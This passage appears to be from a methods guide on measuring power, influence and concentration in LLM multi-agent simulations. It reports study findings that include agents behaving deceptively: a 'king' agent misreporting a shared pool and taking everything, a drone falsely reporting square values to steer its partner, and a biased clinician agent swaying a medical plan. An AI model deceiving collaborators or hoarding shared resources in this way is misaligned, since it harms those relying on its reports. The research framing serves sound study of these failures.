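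The Gini coefficient rises when a leader takes nearly everything. In the game with the lying king, Grok 4.1 reached 0.75, the maximum for four agents, which means the king received the whole payoff. Among the six models that Borah analysed in most detail, the king's announcement was false in 108 of 115 rounds, and most of the models understated the pool. Compared with the ordinary king game, letting the king lie did not detectably shorten the pool's life, but it lowered payoff equality by about 0.10. Survival time alone would not have shown this transfer from the peasants to the king.

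The *leader extraction rate* is the share of the remaining pool that the boss or king took after the others had taken theirs, averaged over the rounds. Across the eleven models, its correlation with survival time was −0.86, so pools tended to fail sooner where leaders took more. Payoff equality had a weaker correlation with survival time, about 0.67 when calculated from Borah's published averages. With only eleven models, this difference in strength could be chance. Part of the stronger correlation also follows from the rules, since a leader who takes everything ends the game.

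Even the leader extraction rate can mislead. GPT-5's leader took 37.3% of the remainder as boss and 37.5% as king, yet the pool survived under the boss and collapsed under the king. The difference came from the other three agents. GPT-5's workers took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8% of their decisions, while its peasants did so in 64%. Borah describes the peasants' reasoning as defeatist, since they expected an unrestrained king to make cooperation futile. The size of the pool would have revealed the problem in both games. In a simulation without a shared pool, total payoff is the nearest equivalent.

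The models could have been acting out the word "king", so Borah repeated the king game with two models, replacing the titles with neutral letters. GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five games and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it in all five, so for these models the leader's powers seem to matter more than the title.

Human kings also took much less than GPT-4o-mini's. In the 2011 laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker on which SovSim is based, kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of SovSim, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. The people took less even though their game gave them less reason to hold back, since they played only one round and had no future income to protect.

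### How much concentration is normal

Resources are rarely shared equally even in harmless runs, so zero is usually a poor baseline for the Gini coefficient. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a better one in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown bands, for populations of language-model agents. Each of the 13 populations used a single model, and each agent had a persona with favourite genres. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

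For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight more worlds, they saw these counts and the songs were ranked by them. The Gini coefficient here measures how unevenly recommendations were spread across songs, not inequality among agents. It averaged 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 when they saw the counts and 0.794 when the songs were also ranked by popularity.

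No agent behind the first figure could see what any other had chosen, although the figure alone might suggest copying. The rise above the baseline, which was 0.260 with visible counts and 0.348 with the ranked list, is better evidence of social influence. In the original experiment with people, the baseline was only 0.187, and the corresponding rises were 0.153 and 0.311.

The Gini rose much less in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than in the other models, a difference the averages don't show. It rose by 0.129 and 0.194 in reasoning models, less than it did among people, and by 0.342 and 0.443 in the others. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to the songs, decided how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative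 benchmark.

Two worlds can have the same Gini coefficient but entirely different hits, so the researchers also checked which songs won. In the worlds with ranked lists, GPT-5's recommendations had a correlation of 0.815 with the choices its agents made independently, so the successful songs were mostly ones these agents would have liked anyway. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, that correlation was only 0.118. Songs in its worlds succeeded because they had an early lead, and the choices of the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with those of all later agents.

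Early accidents can fade if later choices depend more on the songs themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, the second half of the downloads matched independent preferences better than the first half. Among the language models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that early accidents might still have faded in longer runs.

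Work can become concentrated through a similar process. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked together on tasks such as coding and planning. The agents in each group had the same model, instructions and tools. The study divided their work into *claims*, which are intermediate results that agents produce and then revise, contradict, combine or split into subtasks. It then measured the share of claims that came from the most active agents.

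In large groups, the top 10% of agents did up to 34% of the work, compared with the 10% they would have done if all agents had contributed equally. Venkatesh and Cui excluded inactive agents from this figure, so idle members do not explain the result.

They attribute the concentration to *preferential attachment*, the tendency of claims that have already attracted responses to attract more. In their model, the probability that an agent responds next to claim *i* is

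P(*i*) = *x*ᵢᵝ / Σⱼ *x*ⱼᵝ

where *x*ᵢ is the number of responses the claim has already led to and β is the strength of the effect. If β is 0, earlier responses make no difference. If β is 1, a claim with eight responses is four times as likely to get the next one as a claim with two. The measured effect grew stronger as groups grew larger, and the conditions with higher β also had more concentrated effort.

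The comparison with exactly equal contributions probably exaggerates the excess, because luck also makes some agents busier than others. If every agent were equally likely to produce each claim and produced five on average, the most active 10% would account for about 18% of the claims even without preferential attachment. In a group like this one, 18% would therefore be a fairer starting point than 10%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since Venkatesh and Cui also compared the responses to claims with a baseline in which earlier activity has no effect.

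### One agent can move the index

In a small population, the Gini may depend heavily on one or two agents. In the example, removing A1 from the eight agents lowers the Gini from 0.40 to 0.25.

In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents earn credits by extending one another's reasoning. They predicted that the Gini coefficient of the agents' activity scores, which reflect accumulated credits, would exceed 0.7, but it was about 0.58.

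Lei and Lei estimated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which draws 22 agents at random from the original 22, allowing repeats, and recalculates the Gini. Over 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the values ran from 0.41 to 0.72. A few agents held much of the total score, so each result depended on how often the draw included them. Because the interval contains 0.7, Lei and Lei call the test of their prediction inconclusive.

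The Gini looked much more certain than this in three snapshots taken over less than three days, which gave 0.582, 0.579 and 0.577. But the snapshots recorded the same agents with scores that had mostly accumulated earlier, so they were not independent measurements. Frequent readings from a single run can make an index look precise when a different set of agents might have given a very different value.

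The Gini also varied by resource. In Lei and Lei's data, it was 0.577 for scores and 0.745 for contributions. One agent had made 33,952 contributions and another only 2,928, yet their scores were similar, at 20,141 and 18,907. Combining agents that apparently belonged to the same entity raised the Gini for scores to 0.625.

Top shares depend on how many agents the researcher counts as the top. On 19 October, the four highest-scoring agents had 97.2% of the total score. Six days later, after two changes to the platform's rules, they had 49.4%, but the top ten still had more than 92%, leaving less than 8% for the other twelve. The top ten's earlier share is not on record, but it must have been at least 97.2% because the top ten include the top four. Credits had spread from a very small group to a slightly larger one, although the top-four share alone suggests that the concentration had largely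 ended.

The changes came close together and one altered several things at once, so the study cannot show which change mattered. Its first author also runs the platform, and Lei and Lei did not preregister their predictions. The study is better evidence of how uncertain these indices are than of how agent markets usually develop.

### When concentration is harmless

Some concentration is just specialization. Suppose that A1 buys computing time for all of group A and so receives the group's budget. If it then passes 10 to each of its three partners, all eight agents end up with 14, and the Gini falls from 0.40 to 0. A Gini measured before the transfers would reflect an administrative step rather than an inequality. Any such transfers should appear in the log.

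Concentrated work can be useful too. Venkatesh and Cui argue that large chains of claims help a group explore difficult problems. Task success was highest at moderate levels of activity and dropped at the highest levels, where 68% of runs failed. The busiest agents in the failed runs spent more of their effort contradicting claims and less combining them. The top share alone would not have shown whether a group was combining claims or stuck contradicting them.

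The researchers then changed the system so that when a chain of claims was branching much faster than agents were combining the results, the agents had to merge the branches before continuing. Task success rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and on who could communicate with whom. Effort also became less concentrated, though it remained unequal. Because task success and concentration changed together, the experiment does not show that reducing concentration caused the improvement. Gains were larger in settings where merging had lagged furthest behind, which fits the researchers' view that the lack of merging was the main problem.

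If identical agents start from the same position in repeated runs and a different one ends up with the most resources each time, the winner's skill cannot be the reason. The concentration might still be useful, because a group may need a coordinator, no matter which agent it is. A researcher would then want to compare how well the other agents do with and without the concentration.

Total payoff can rise while most agents receive less. When GPT-5 played the boss game in SovSim, total payoff rose slightly, from 925 in the symmetric game to 942. If the three workers earned about the same as one another, the reported Gini coefficient implies that each received roughly 216, compared with 231 before, while the boss received about 294. Whether the workers' loss is justified depends on what the boss contributes, and in this game the boss had no task except to take its share.

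Low earnings do not imply a lack of power, either. If A2 had the deciding vote on every funding request, it could be the most powerful agent in the population despite earning only 4.

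## Influence: who can change the result

Giving A2 such a vote would not change the Gini coefficient of earnings. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to measure power and separates concentration measures from game-theoretic ones, which estimate how likely an actor is to be decisive in a winning group.

### Decisive votes

Suppose agents P, Q and R control a shared budget. P has 50 votes, Q has 49 and R has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A *coalition* is a set of agents that vote for the proposal together. Three coalitions can pass it: P with Q, P with R, and all three agents. An agent is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it.

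The *Banzhaf index* counts how many coalitions each agent is decisive in. P is decisive in all three, Q only in the coalition of P and Q, and R only in the coalition of P and R. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* imagines the agents joining one at a time and credits the agent whose votes bring the total to 51.

| Order of joining | Agent that brings the total to 51 |
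|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Q |
| P, R, Q | R |
| Q, P, R | P |
| Q, R, P | P |
| R, P, Q | P |
| R, Q, P | P |

P gets the credit in four of the six orders, and Q and R get it in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. On both indices, Q has the same power as R despite having 49 times as many votes, because each can pass a proposal only with P.

If Q gave one vote to P, P could pass anything alone and the other two would have no power, but the Gini coefficient of the votes would rise only from 0.327 to 0.333.

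Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, give general formulas for both indices, as sums over every coalition *S* that contains agent *i*:

Banzhaf(*i*) = Σ [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Shapley(*i*) = Σ [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)] × (*n* − |*S*|)! (|*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

Here *n* is the number of agents, |*S*| is the size of the coalition, and *v*(*S*) is 1 if the coalition can pass the proposal and 0 if it can't. The first formula gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for P, Q and R. Dividing each value by their total gives the shares above. The second formula gives the Shapley–Shubik shares directly.

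The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of joining a coalition as equally likely. Neither accounts for what the agents want. If P and Q always voted together, R would never decide anything, but R's index would stay the same. With a log of the actual votes, one can count how often changing one agent's vote would have changed the result, which measures the agent's influence in those votes rather than under the rules alone.

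The number of coalitions also grows very quickly, from 128 per agent in a population of eight to about 560 trillion per agent in a population of fifty. Researchers can estimate the indices from a random sample of coalitions, and some voting rules have exact shortcuts. Sarpe and colleagues found one for groups of classifiers (programs that assign labels) that have one vote each and choose between two labels. Classifiers that vote the same way contribute equally, so the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of classifiers. With more than two labels, the calculation is slower but still feasible. The method doesn't cover weighted votes like those of P, Q and R. It also measures contributions to correct answers, so the researcher has to know which answers were correct.

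In many agent systems, power lies in permissions rather than formal votes. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a file outside its workspace. For each action, it identifies the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. A participant scores 1 for an action it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. Its authority is its average score over all 599 actions.

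When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was set to ask the user for approval, the assistant could achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user. Its authority was (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. With full access, it could achieve all 599 alone and scored 1. Full access raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but left the user with no say in any of them.

This score can miss differences in influence that the older indices capture. In the budget vote, the smallest winning coalitions are P with Q and P with R, so all three agents would score 1/2, even though nothing can pass without P.

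### Position in the message network

Agents also affect results by talking. A message log can be turned into a network, with a link between two agents if they exchange messages, and *centrality* measures then describe each agent's position in it. *Betweenness centrality* counts how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others:

betweenness(*i*) = Σ σₛₜ(*i*) / σₛₜ

The sum covers every pair of other agents *s* and *t*. The number of shortest paths between them is σₛₜ, and σₛₜ(*i*) is the number of those that pass through *i*. *Eigenvector centrality* gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

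*c*(*i*) = (1/λ) Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *c*(*j*)

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between *i* and *j*, and λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, is a constant that makes the scores consistent. The influence weights in averaging models of opinion come from a similar calculation.

Suppose that in the eight-agent population, the members of each group all exchange messages with one another, but only A2 and B1 communicate between the groups. Every path from A1, A3 or A4 to any of the four members of group B passes through A2, so A2 has a betweenness of 3 × 4 = 12. B1 also has 12, and the other six agents have 0. The eigenvector scores are much closer together. A2 and B1 score only about 1.3 times as high as the rest, because their neighbours are not much better connected than anyone else's.

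These numbers would be the same if A2 ignored everything it received from group B, because a link records only that messages passed between two agents, not that either agent acted on them. As Abeltino and colleagues point out, betweenness counts only shortest paths, while information may take longer routes. Variants that include those routes take more computing time.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) uses centrality to compare winning and losing candidates. Its simulation builds on the shared-resource benchmark GovSim. In most runs, eight agents managed the resource for up to six cycles. Four were candidates, with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive. In each cycle, the candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, everyone chose privately how much to harvest, and then the group talked. For comparison,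 some groups had a single permanent leader and others had none. The researchers ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. Compared with groups under permanent leaders, they harvested 16.7% more and their resource lasted 35.5% longer. The vote itself may not explain much of the difference from leaderless groups, because those groups also lacked policy proposals and members with cooperative personas. Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. Among eight-agent GPT-4o groups told to be truthful, those with elected leaders harvested 179 units on average, compared with 101 under a permanent competitive leader and 221 under a permanent prosocial leader, who cared about the group's reward as well as its own.

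To measure social influence, Faulkner and colleagues added a point to the link from one agent to another whenever the first mentioned the second or nominated it to speak next. Competitive candidates often got no votes, but in groups with one candidate of each type they received 63.4 points, compared with 82.6 for prosocial candidates. The difference was not statistically significant. In groups where most candidates were self-interested, the *individualistic* ones, who cared mainly about their own reward, had the highest eigenvector-type scores, significantly higher than those of prosocial candidates. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that losing candidates often remain "influential outsiders".

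The mentions don't establish influence. "We should follow the competitive candidate's plan" and "The competitive candidate took too many fish" each add one point. The second kind of remark is quite likely because the simulation lets candidates call out one another's behaviour. A lack of statistical significance also doesn't show that two groups received equal attention, especially with only ten runs per setting. A change in other agents' harvests after a losing candidate spoke would be better evidence of influence.

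Losing candidates did affect the result by running down the resource, which they could do without votes or persuasion. In truthful GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 units per cycle, nearly twice the sustainable amount of 6.25.

### Who moves towards whom

Changes of opinion are closer to influence than mentions are. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, built a measure from them. In each round of a debate, every agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and gives reasons. The influence of agent *a* is

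*I*(*a*) = Σ *q*(*b*, *t*) × *m*(*a*, *b*, *t*)

where the sum runs over all other agents *b* and all rounds *t* after the first. The value of *m* is 1 if *b* moved closer to the position that *a* held in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A language model that acts as judge scores the quality of *b*'s reasoning from 0 to 1, and this score is *q*. Unexplained changes of mind therefore count for little.

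Dividing each agent's influence by the total gives shares *p*, and the *influence asymmetry* of the debate is

asymmetry = 1 − *H* / log *A*, with *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *A* is the number of agents. *H* is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Asymmetry is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. With three agents and shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is about 0.42.

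Pitre and colleagues ran debates of up to five rounds with GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some agents represented groups with a stake in Miami city planning, others played American senators, and a third set worked on 100 exam questions with known answers. To check their measure of influence asymmetry, the researchers instructed one agent to dominate a political debate. The score for evenly spread influence, which is lower when asymmetry is higher, fell by 83%, while their other three measures of the debate fell by 26% to 34%. The measure therefore responds to crude domination. But the score also fell by 42% when the researchers made agents agree without evidence, so high asymmetry can have more than one cause.

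People then compared pairs of debates and chose the one with better deliberation. They chose the debate with more evenly spread influence in 65% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic and the model. Whether the agents had reached consensus predicted the choice much less well, at 51% to 57%. However, the researchers had told the annotators to consider fairness of influence, so the instructions produced some of this agreement. Each topic also had only 60 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if every pair counted towards each figure.

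On the exam questions, evenly spread influence correlated with correct answers (0.50 to 0.55), but accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several of the study's measures. If one agent knows the answer and the others don't, the others should move towards that agent's answer. Pitre and colleagues partly avoided this situation by giving the agents complementary roles, such as sceptic and evidence reader. They warn that the measures do not guarantee that an outcome is correct or safe.

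The formula has two further weaknesses. First, it credits an agent whenever another agent moves toward its position, even if a third agent made the convincing argument. If A1 persuades B1 to support a proposal that A3 silently supports, A1 and A3 get equal credit. Second, it gives no credit to an agent that persuades others to keep their current positions.

The normal level of asymmetry also depends on group size. In the political debates, average asymmetry was 0.34 with three agents, 0.20 with five and 0.16 with seven, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the average three-agent debate. Small groups have few changes of opinion to count, and if the only change in a debate is towards a single agent, asymmetry is 1.

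### Rerunning the simulation without a message

None of these measures shows what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In a simulation, researchers can find out with a *counterfactual test*. They save the complete state of the run just before a message, restart from that point with the message changed or removed, and measure how much the outcome changes.

Language models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, so a difference between the original log and a single altered restart could easily be due to chance. Suppose B1 recommends a funding request, and the group approves it in 16 of 20 restarts with B1's message and in 7 of 20 without it. The estimated influence of the message is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, with a 95% margin of about 0.27.

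Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse one. An auditor and a summariser then decided the final plan. In one version, the instructions for these last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced but noted that authorities can be wrong. The final plan followed the clinician in all ten runs with this description and in none of the ten without it.

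The clinician recommended the worse plan in both versions, so its influence depended on how the other agents regarded it. A researcher who removed its message only in the version without the description would probably have found no influence. The result of a counterfactual test may therefore not hold in a system with different instructions.

Removing one agent at a time can also miss influence that several agents share. If P, Q and R all vote for a proposal, it still passes without Q or without R, so neither appears to matter. But if R had already left, removing Q would defeat the proposal. Sarpe and colleagues make the same objection, that leave-one-out tests examine only one of the many possible coalitions. Similarly, when two agents in a debate make the same argument, removing either one may change nothing. Removing both would reveal their influence, but trying every combination brings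 back the heavy computation of the power indices, and each combination now needs its own set of simulation runs.

### Controlling what others know

An agent may determine a decision by choosing what the others learn. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, two drones explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. Only one drone could see the values, and the other depended entirely on its reports. Both were supposed to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight trials, 72 of the 128 reported values were false. The most common false reports gave a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which could steer the partner away from the best squares.

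Huang and colleagues interpret this as calculated deception, but they did not test a drone that had no score of its own, so some of the false reports could be careless mistakes. Restarting each round with the true values would at least show how much the false reports harmed the partner.

Private knowledge can be an advantage even without lies. In Huang and colleagues' bargaining experiment, a supplier and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. The supplier knew its cost *c*, and the buyer knew the most it would pay, *m*. If they agreed on a price *p*, the supplier's share of the possible gain was

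*I* = (*p* − *c*) / (*m* − *c*)

The researchers used two pairs of values, with a cost of 40 and a limit of 120 in the first and a cost of 70 and a limit of 150 in the second. The supplier received one of four levels of information:

| Level | What the supplier knew about the buyer |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Weak | A vague hint that the buyer was in a hurry |
| Moderate | Confirmation of the hurry, and that there was no other supplier |
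| High | All of this, and the buyer's exact limit |

The supplier's share was highest when it knew the limit, reaching 0.56 with the first pair of values and 0.68 with the second. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an equal split of the gain. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share with the first pair and raised it with the second. At the moderate level with the second pair, the two sides almost never agreed.

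With no deal there is no price, so the index is undefined, even though both sides have lost a possible gain of 80. Averaging the index over completed deals would leave out these worst outcomes, so it makes sense to report the agreement rate as well.

Deals can fail even if the supplier does not abuse its knowledge. Hammond and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite, who showed that efficient trade cannot be guaranteed when buyer and seller each have private information about how much they value a good. The control condition already had this problem. The experiment was also small, with three runs per group. Huang and colleagues publish agreement counts by group number but do not say which information level each group had. Knowing the limit plausibly helped the supplier, but the collapse at the moderate level needs to be replicated.

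The elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' study had a similar advantage. Only the leader saw how much each agent had really harvested, and the leader then wrote the report that opened the group's discussion. When the instructions allowed agents to deceive, the average harvest of GPT-4o groups with elected leaders fell from 179 to 168. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not establish how much damage false reports did.

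### An unused veto, a persuader and a gatekeeper

Suppose three agents in the eight-agent population have different kinds of power. A2 can veto any funding request but never does. B1 has no vote, but the voters usually adopt its recommendations. B4 has no vote either, but it writes the summaries that are the voters' only source of information about each request.

| Measure | A2, the unused veto | B1, the persuader | B4, the gatekeeper |
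|---|---|---|---|
| Power index | High | Zero | Zero |
| Centrality | Low if A2 rarely sends messages | High if B1 talks to many agents, persuasive or not | High, even if the summaries are accurate |
| Share of influence in the debate measure | Low unless others move towards A2's opinion | High | Zero if B4 states no opinion |
| Rerun without the agent's messages | No change if A2 was silent | Large change, unless another agent makes the same case | Large change, partly because voters have no information |

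A2's veto may matter even though the log contains no sign of it, because other agents might avoid requests that they expect A2 to block. The peasants played by GPT-5 in SovSim also acted on what they expected of the king. Restarting the run without the veto rule could reveal this effect, if the other agents then made different requests. Removing only A2's messages would not reveal it.

The counterfactual test shows B1's influence most clearly, and the debate measure can help researchers choose which messages are worth testing with a rerun. B1's power index of zero correctly describes the rules, but a researcher who computed only the index would conclude that B1 had no effect on funding.

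B4 is the hardest to assess. Deleting its summaries shows how much the voters need information, which could be a great deal even if B4 is honest. The researcher can test whether B4 steers the decisions by replacing each summary with an accurate and complete one and checking whether the votes change. The same substitution would work for SovSim's king, who could misreport the size of the pool. The researcher can write the accurate versions because the simulation's record contains the facts that the other agents never saw.

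## Opinion-dynamics models as a baseline

Rerunning a simulation can show whether one message changed the result, but researchers cannot do this for every message in a long log. A first step that takes less computation is to compare the run with an *opinion-dynamics model*, a rule for how agents' opinions respond to one another. If the rule describes ordinary social influence well, its prediction can serve as a baseline, and a run that ends far from it needs an explanation other than ordinary influence.

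Suppose average support for a proposal rises from 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model predicted 0.58, ordinary influence accounts for almost all of the rise. If it predicted 0.35, something the model leaves out probably moved the agents, which might be a secret instruction to some of them or a good argument.

### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these models in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of all opinions, including its own:

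*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose agent K gives a weight of 0.8 to its own opinion and 0.1 each to those of L and M. L and M each give 0.4 to K's opinion, 0.6 to their own and nothing to each other's. K starts at 0.9, and L and M start at 0.1. After one round, K is at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.74, and L and M are each at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

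| Round | K | L | M | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| In the long run | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Two of the three agents started out strongly opposed, yet the group ends up mildly in favour. The reason is that K has more influence. An agent's *influence weight* is the share of the final consensus that its starting opinion determines. The influence weights *v* add up to 1 and satisfy

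*v*ⱼ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ

so an agent is influential if influential agents give it a lot of weight, which is also the idea behind eigenvector centrality. In this example, the influence weights are 2/3 for K and 1/6 each for L and M. The consensus is therefore 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.1, or 0.63.

A run like this would match the model perfectly and go unflagged, even though one agent determined two thirds of the result. If K ignored the others completely, its influence weight would be 1 and the group would settle at 0.9, also as the model predicts. A researcher looking for power asymmetry therefore has to examine the fitted weights as well as any mismatch between model and run.

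### Stubborn agents and separate camps

In DeGroot's model, agents always reach consensus if each of them gives some weight to its own opinion and influence can travel, directly or through others, from every agent to every other. Real groups often don't. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a version in which each agent's starting opinion keeps pulling it back:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + λ *x*ᵢ(0)

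The number λ measures stubbornness. At 0 the rule is the same as DeGroot's, and at 1 nobody changes their mind. When λ is above 0, disagreement normally lasts. For example, if K, L and M all have a λ of 0.2, K settles at about 0.71 and the other two at about 0.48.

*Bounded-confidence* models explain disagreement differently, by assuming that agents ignore opinions too far from their own. According to Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, two groups of researchers presented such models independently in 2000. In the version that Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, analyse alongside the two averaging models, each agent moves to the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own:

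*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = average of all *x*ⱼ(*t*) for which |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≤ ε

Suppose five agents have opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and ε is 0.25. The lower three are all within 0.25 of one another, so each moves to their average, 0.2. The upper two move to 0.75. The two groups are now 0.55 apart, which is more than ε, so they never influence each other.

With a threshold of 0.45, the agent at 0.3 would also take account of the one at 0.7, and the whole group would agree on about 0.41 after three rounds. The threshold can therefore determine whether a split is normal or surprising. A researcher should estimate it from other runs, because choosing it to fit the run being examined could make a split that needed attention look normal.

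In the other version, by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, agents meet in random pairs. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence* gives a form in which both agents move to the midpoint of their opinions if those opinions are close enough, and otherwise stay where they are. The five agents would end up in the same two camps, but more gradually.

| Model | Usual long-run result | Result that would be surprising |
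|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | One shared opinion | Lasting disagreement |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Disagreement that narrows but remains | Complete agreement between very stubborn agents |
| Bounded confidence | One or more separate camps | Agents moving towards opinions beyond their threshold |

Two lasting camps would thus depart from DeGroot's model but be an ordinary result under bounded confidence, even if they scored high on a polarization index.

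### Fitting the models to language-model agents

Researchers need to estimate the weights of any of these models from logs before using it as a baseline. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz et al., 2026) estimates them for populations of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each population used a small open language model from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 family. The instructions gave every agent a stance, from complete opposition to strong support. At each step, one agent read up to ten posts by agents linked to it, wrote a private justification and then published a post. Software scored each post's opinion by comparing the post with one text in favour of the topic's statement and one against.

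The researchers tried eight models built from a few components. Leaving out one refinement, the fullest predicts an agent's next opinion as

λ(self) × own current opinion + λ(neigh) × neighbours' average + λ(start) × own starting opinion + λ(bias) × *b*

The four weights add up to 1. The *bias*, *b*, is a single opinion that all agents drift towards regardless of what they read. The refinement gives more weight to neighbours with similar opinions, much like a gradual form of bounded confidence.

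For each language model and topic, Probine and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the squared prediction errors in 24 runs. They then tested the fitted model on eight other runs. Each run had its own randomly generated network, so the test shows whether the weights generalise to networks not used in the fitting.

Adding the bias term reduced the accumulated error in the population's average opinion by up to 88%. Stubbornness hardly improved the predictions at all, and extra weight for like-minded neighbours changed the error by a few percent at most. Across the nine combinations of language model and topic, the fitted values were in these ranges:

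| Component | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Own current opinion | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Neighbours' opinions | 0.004 to 0.17 |
| Own starting opinion | 0 to 0.04 |
| Bias | 0.17 to 0.37 |

The large weight on an agent's current opinion mostly reflects how short the time steps are. In the long run, the balance between the other three weights matters more, and it can be very one-sided. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, neighbours had a weight of 0.004, the starting opinion 0.04 and the bias 0.29, with *b* at 0.85. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that a population that starts entirely at −1, complete opposition, would end up at about 0.63, and one that starts entirely at +1 would end up at about 0.87. In DeGroot's model, neither population's opinions would change.

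A researcher who used DeGroot's model as the baseline here would flag almost every run, because the agents drift towards an opinion that many of them never held. The bias term removes most of these flags, but it doesn't explain the drift. Probine and colleagues warn that the term may combine the language model's leanings with effects of the prompts and of the software that scores the posts. For example, if the software scored every post slightly too favourably, the fitted bias would include that error.

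The bias also made little difference to the error in predicting the variance of opinions (how spread out they are). The baseline should therefore make it easier to detect a run in which the average shifts unexpectedly than one in which the population splits into camps around the usual average.

Probine and colleagues estimated a separate weight for every pair of linked agents, as in the example with K, L and M, on two fixed networks. This slightly improved the fit to the runs used for estimation. On new runs, the error in the average opinion fell from 0.207 to 0.192 for Gemma 3 on vaccines but rose from 0.249 to 0.310 for Llama 3.1 on climate. The extra weights had probably captured chance features of the earlier runs. Influence weights calculated from them would therefore be an unreliable measure of who has power, at least when estimated from about 30 short runs.

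Models with no social influence also did well, and for several combinations they gave the best predictions on at least one measure. Neighbours received some weight in every fit, but a good fit alone does not establish that the influence is social. With only eight test runs per combination, small differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

Some simulations have an opinion model built in. In *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026), 100 agents use a language model to write posts about immigration, but each agent's attitude is a number that a programmed formula moves towards the average of its peers. Fitting DeGroot's model to such a run would partly recover that formula, so a close match would be weak evidence about how language models influence one another.

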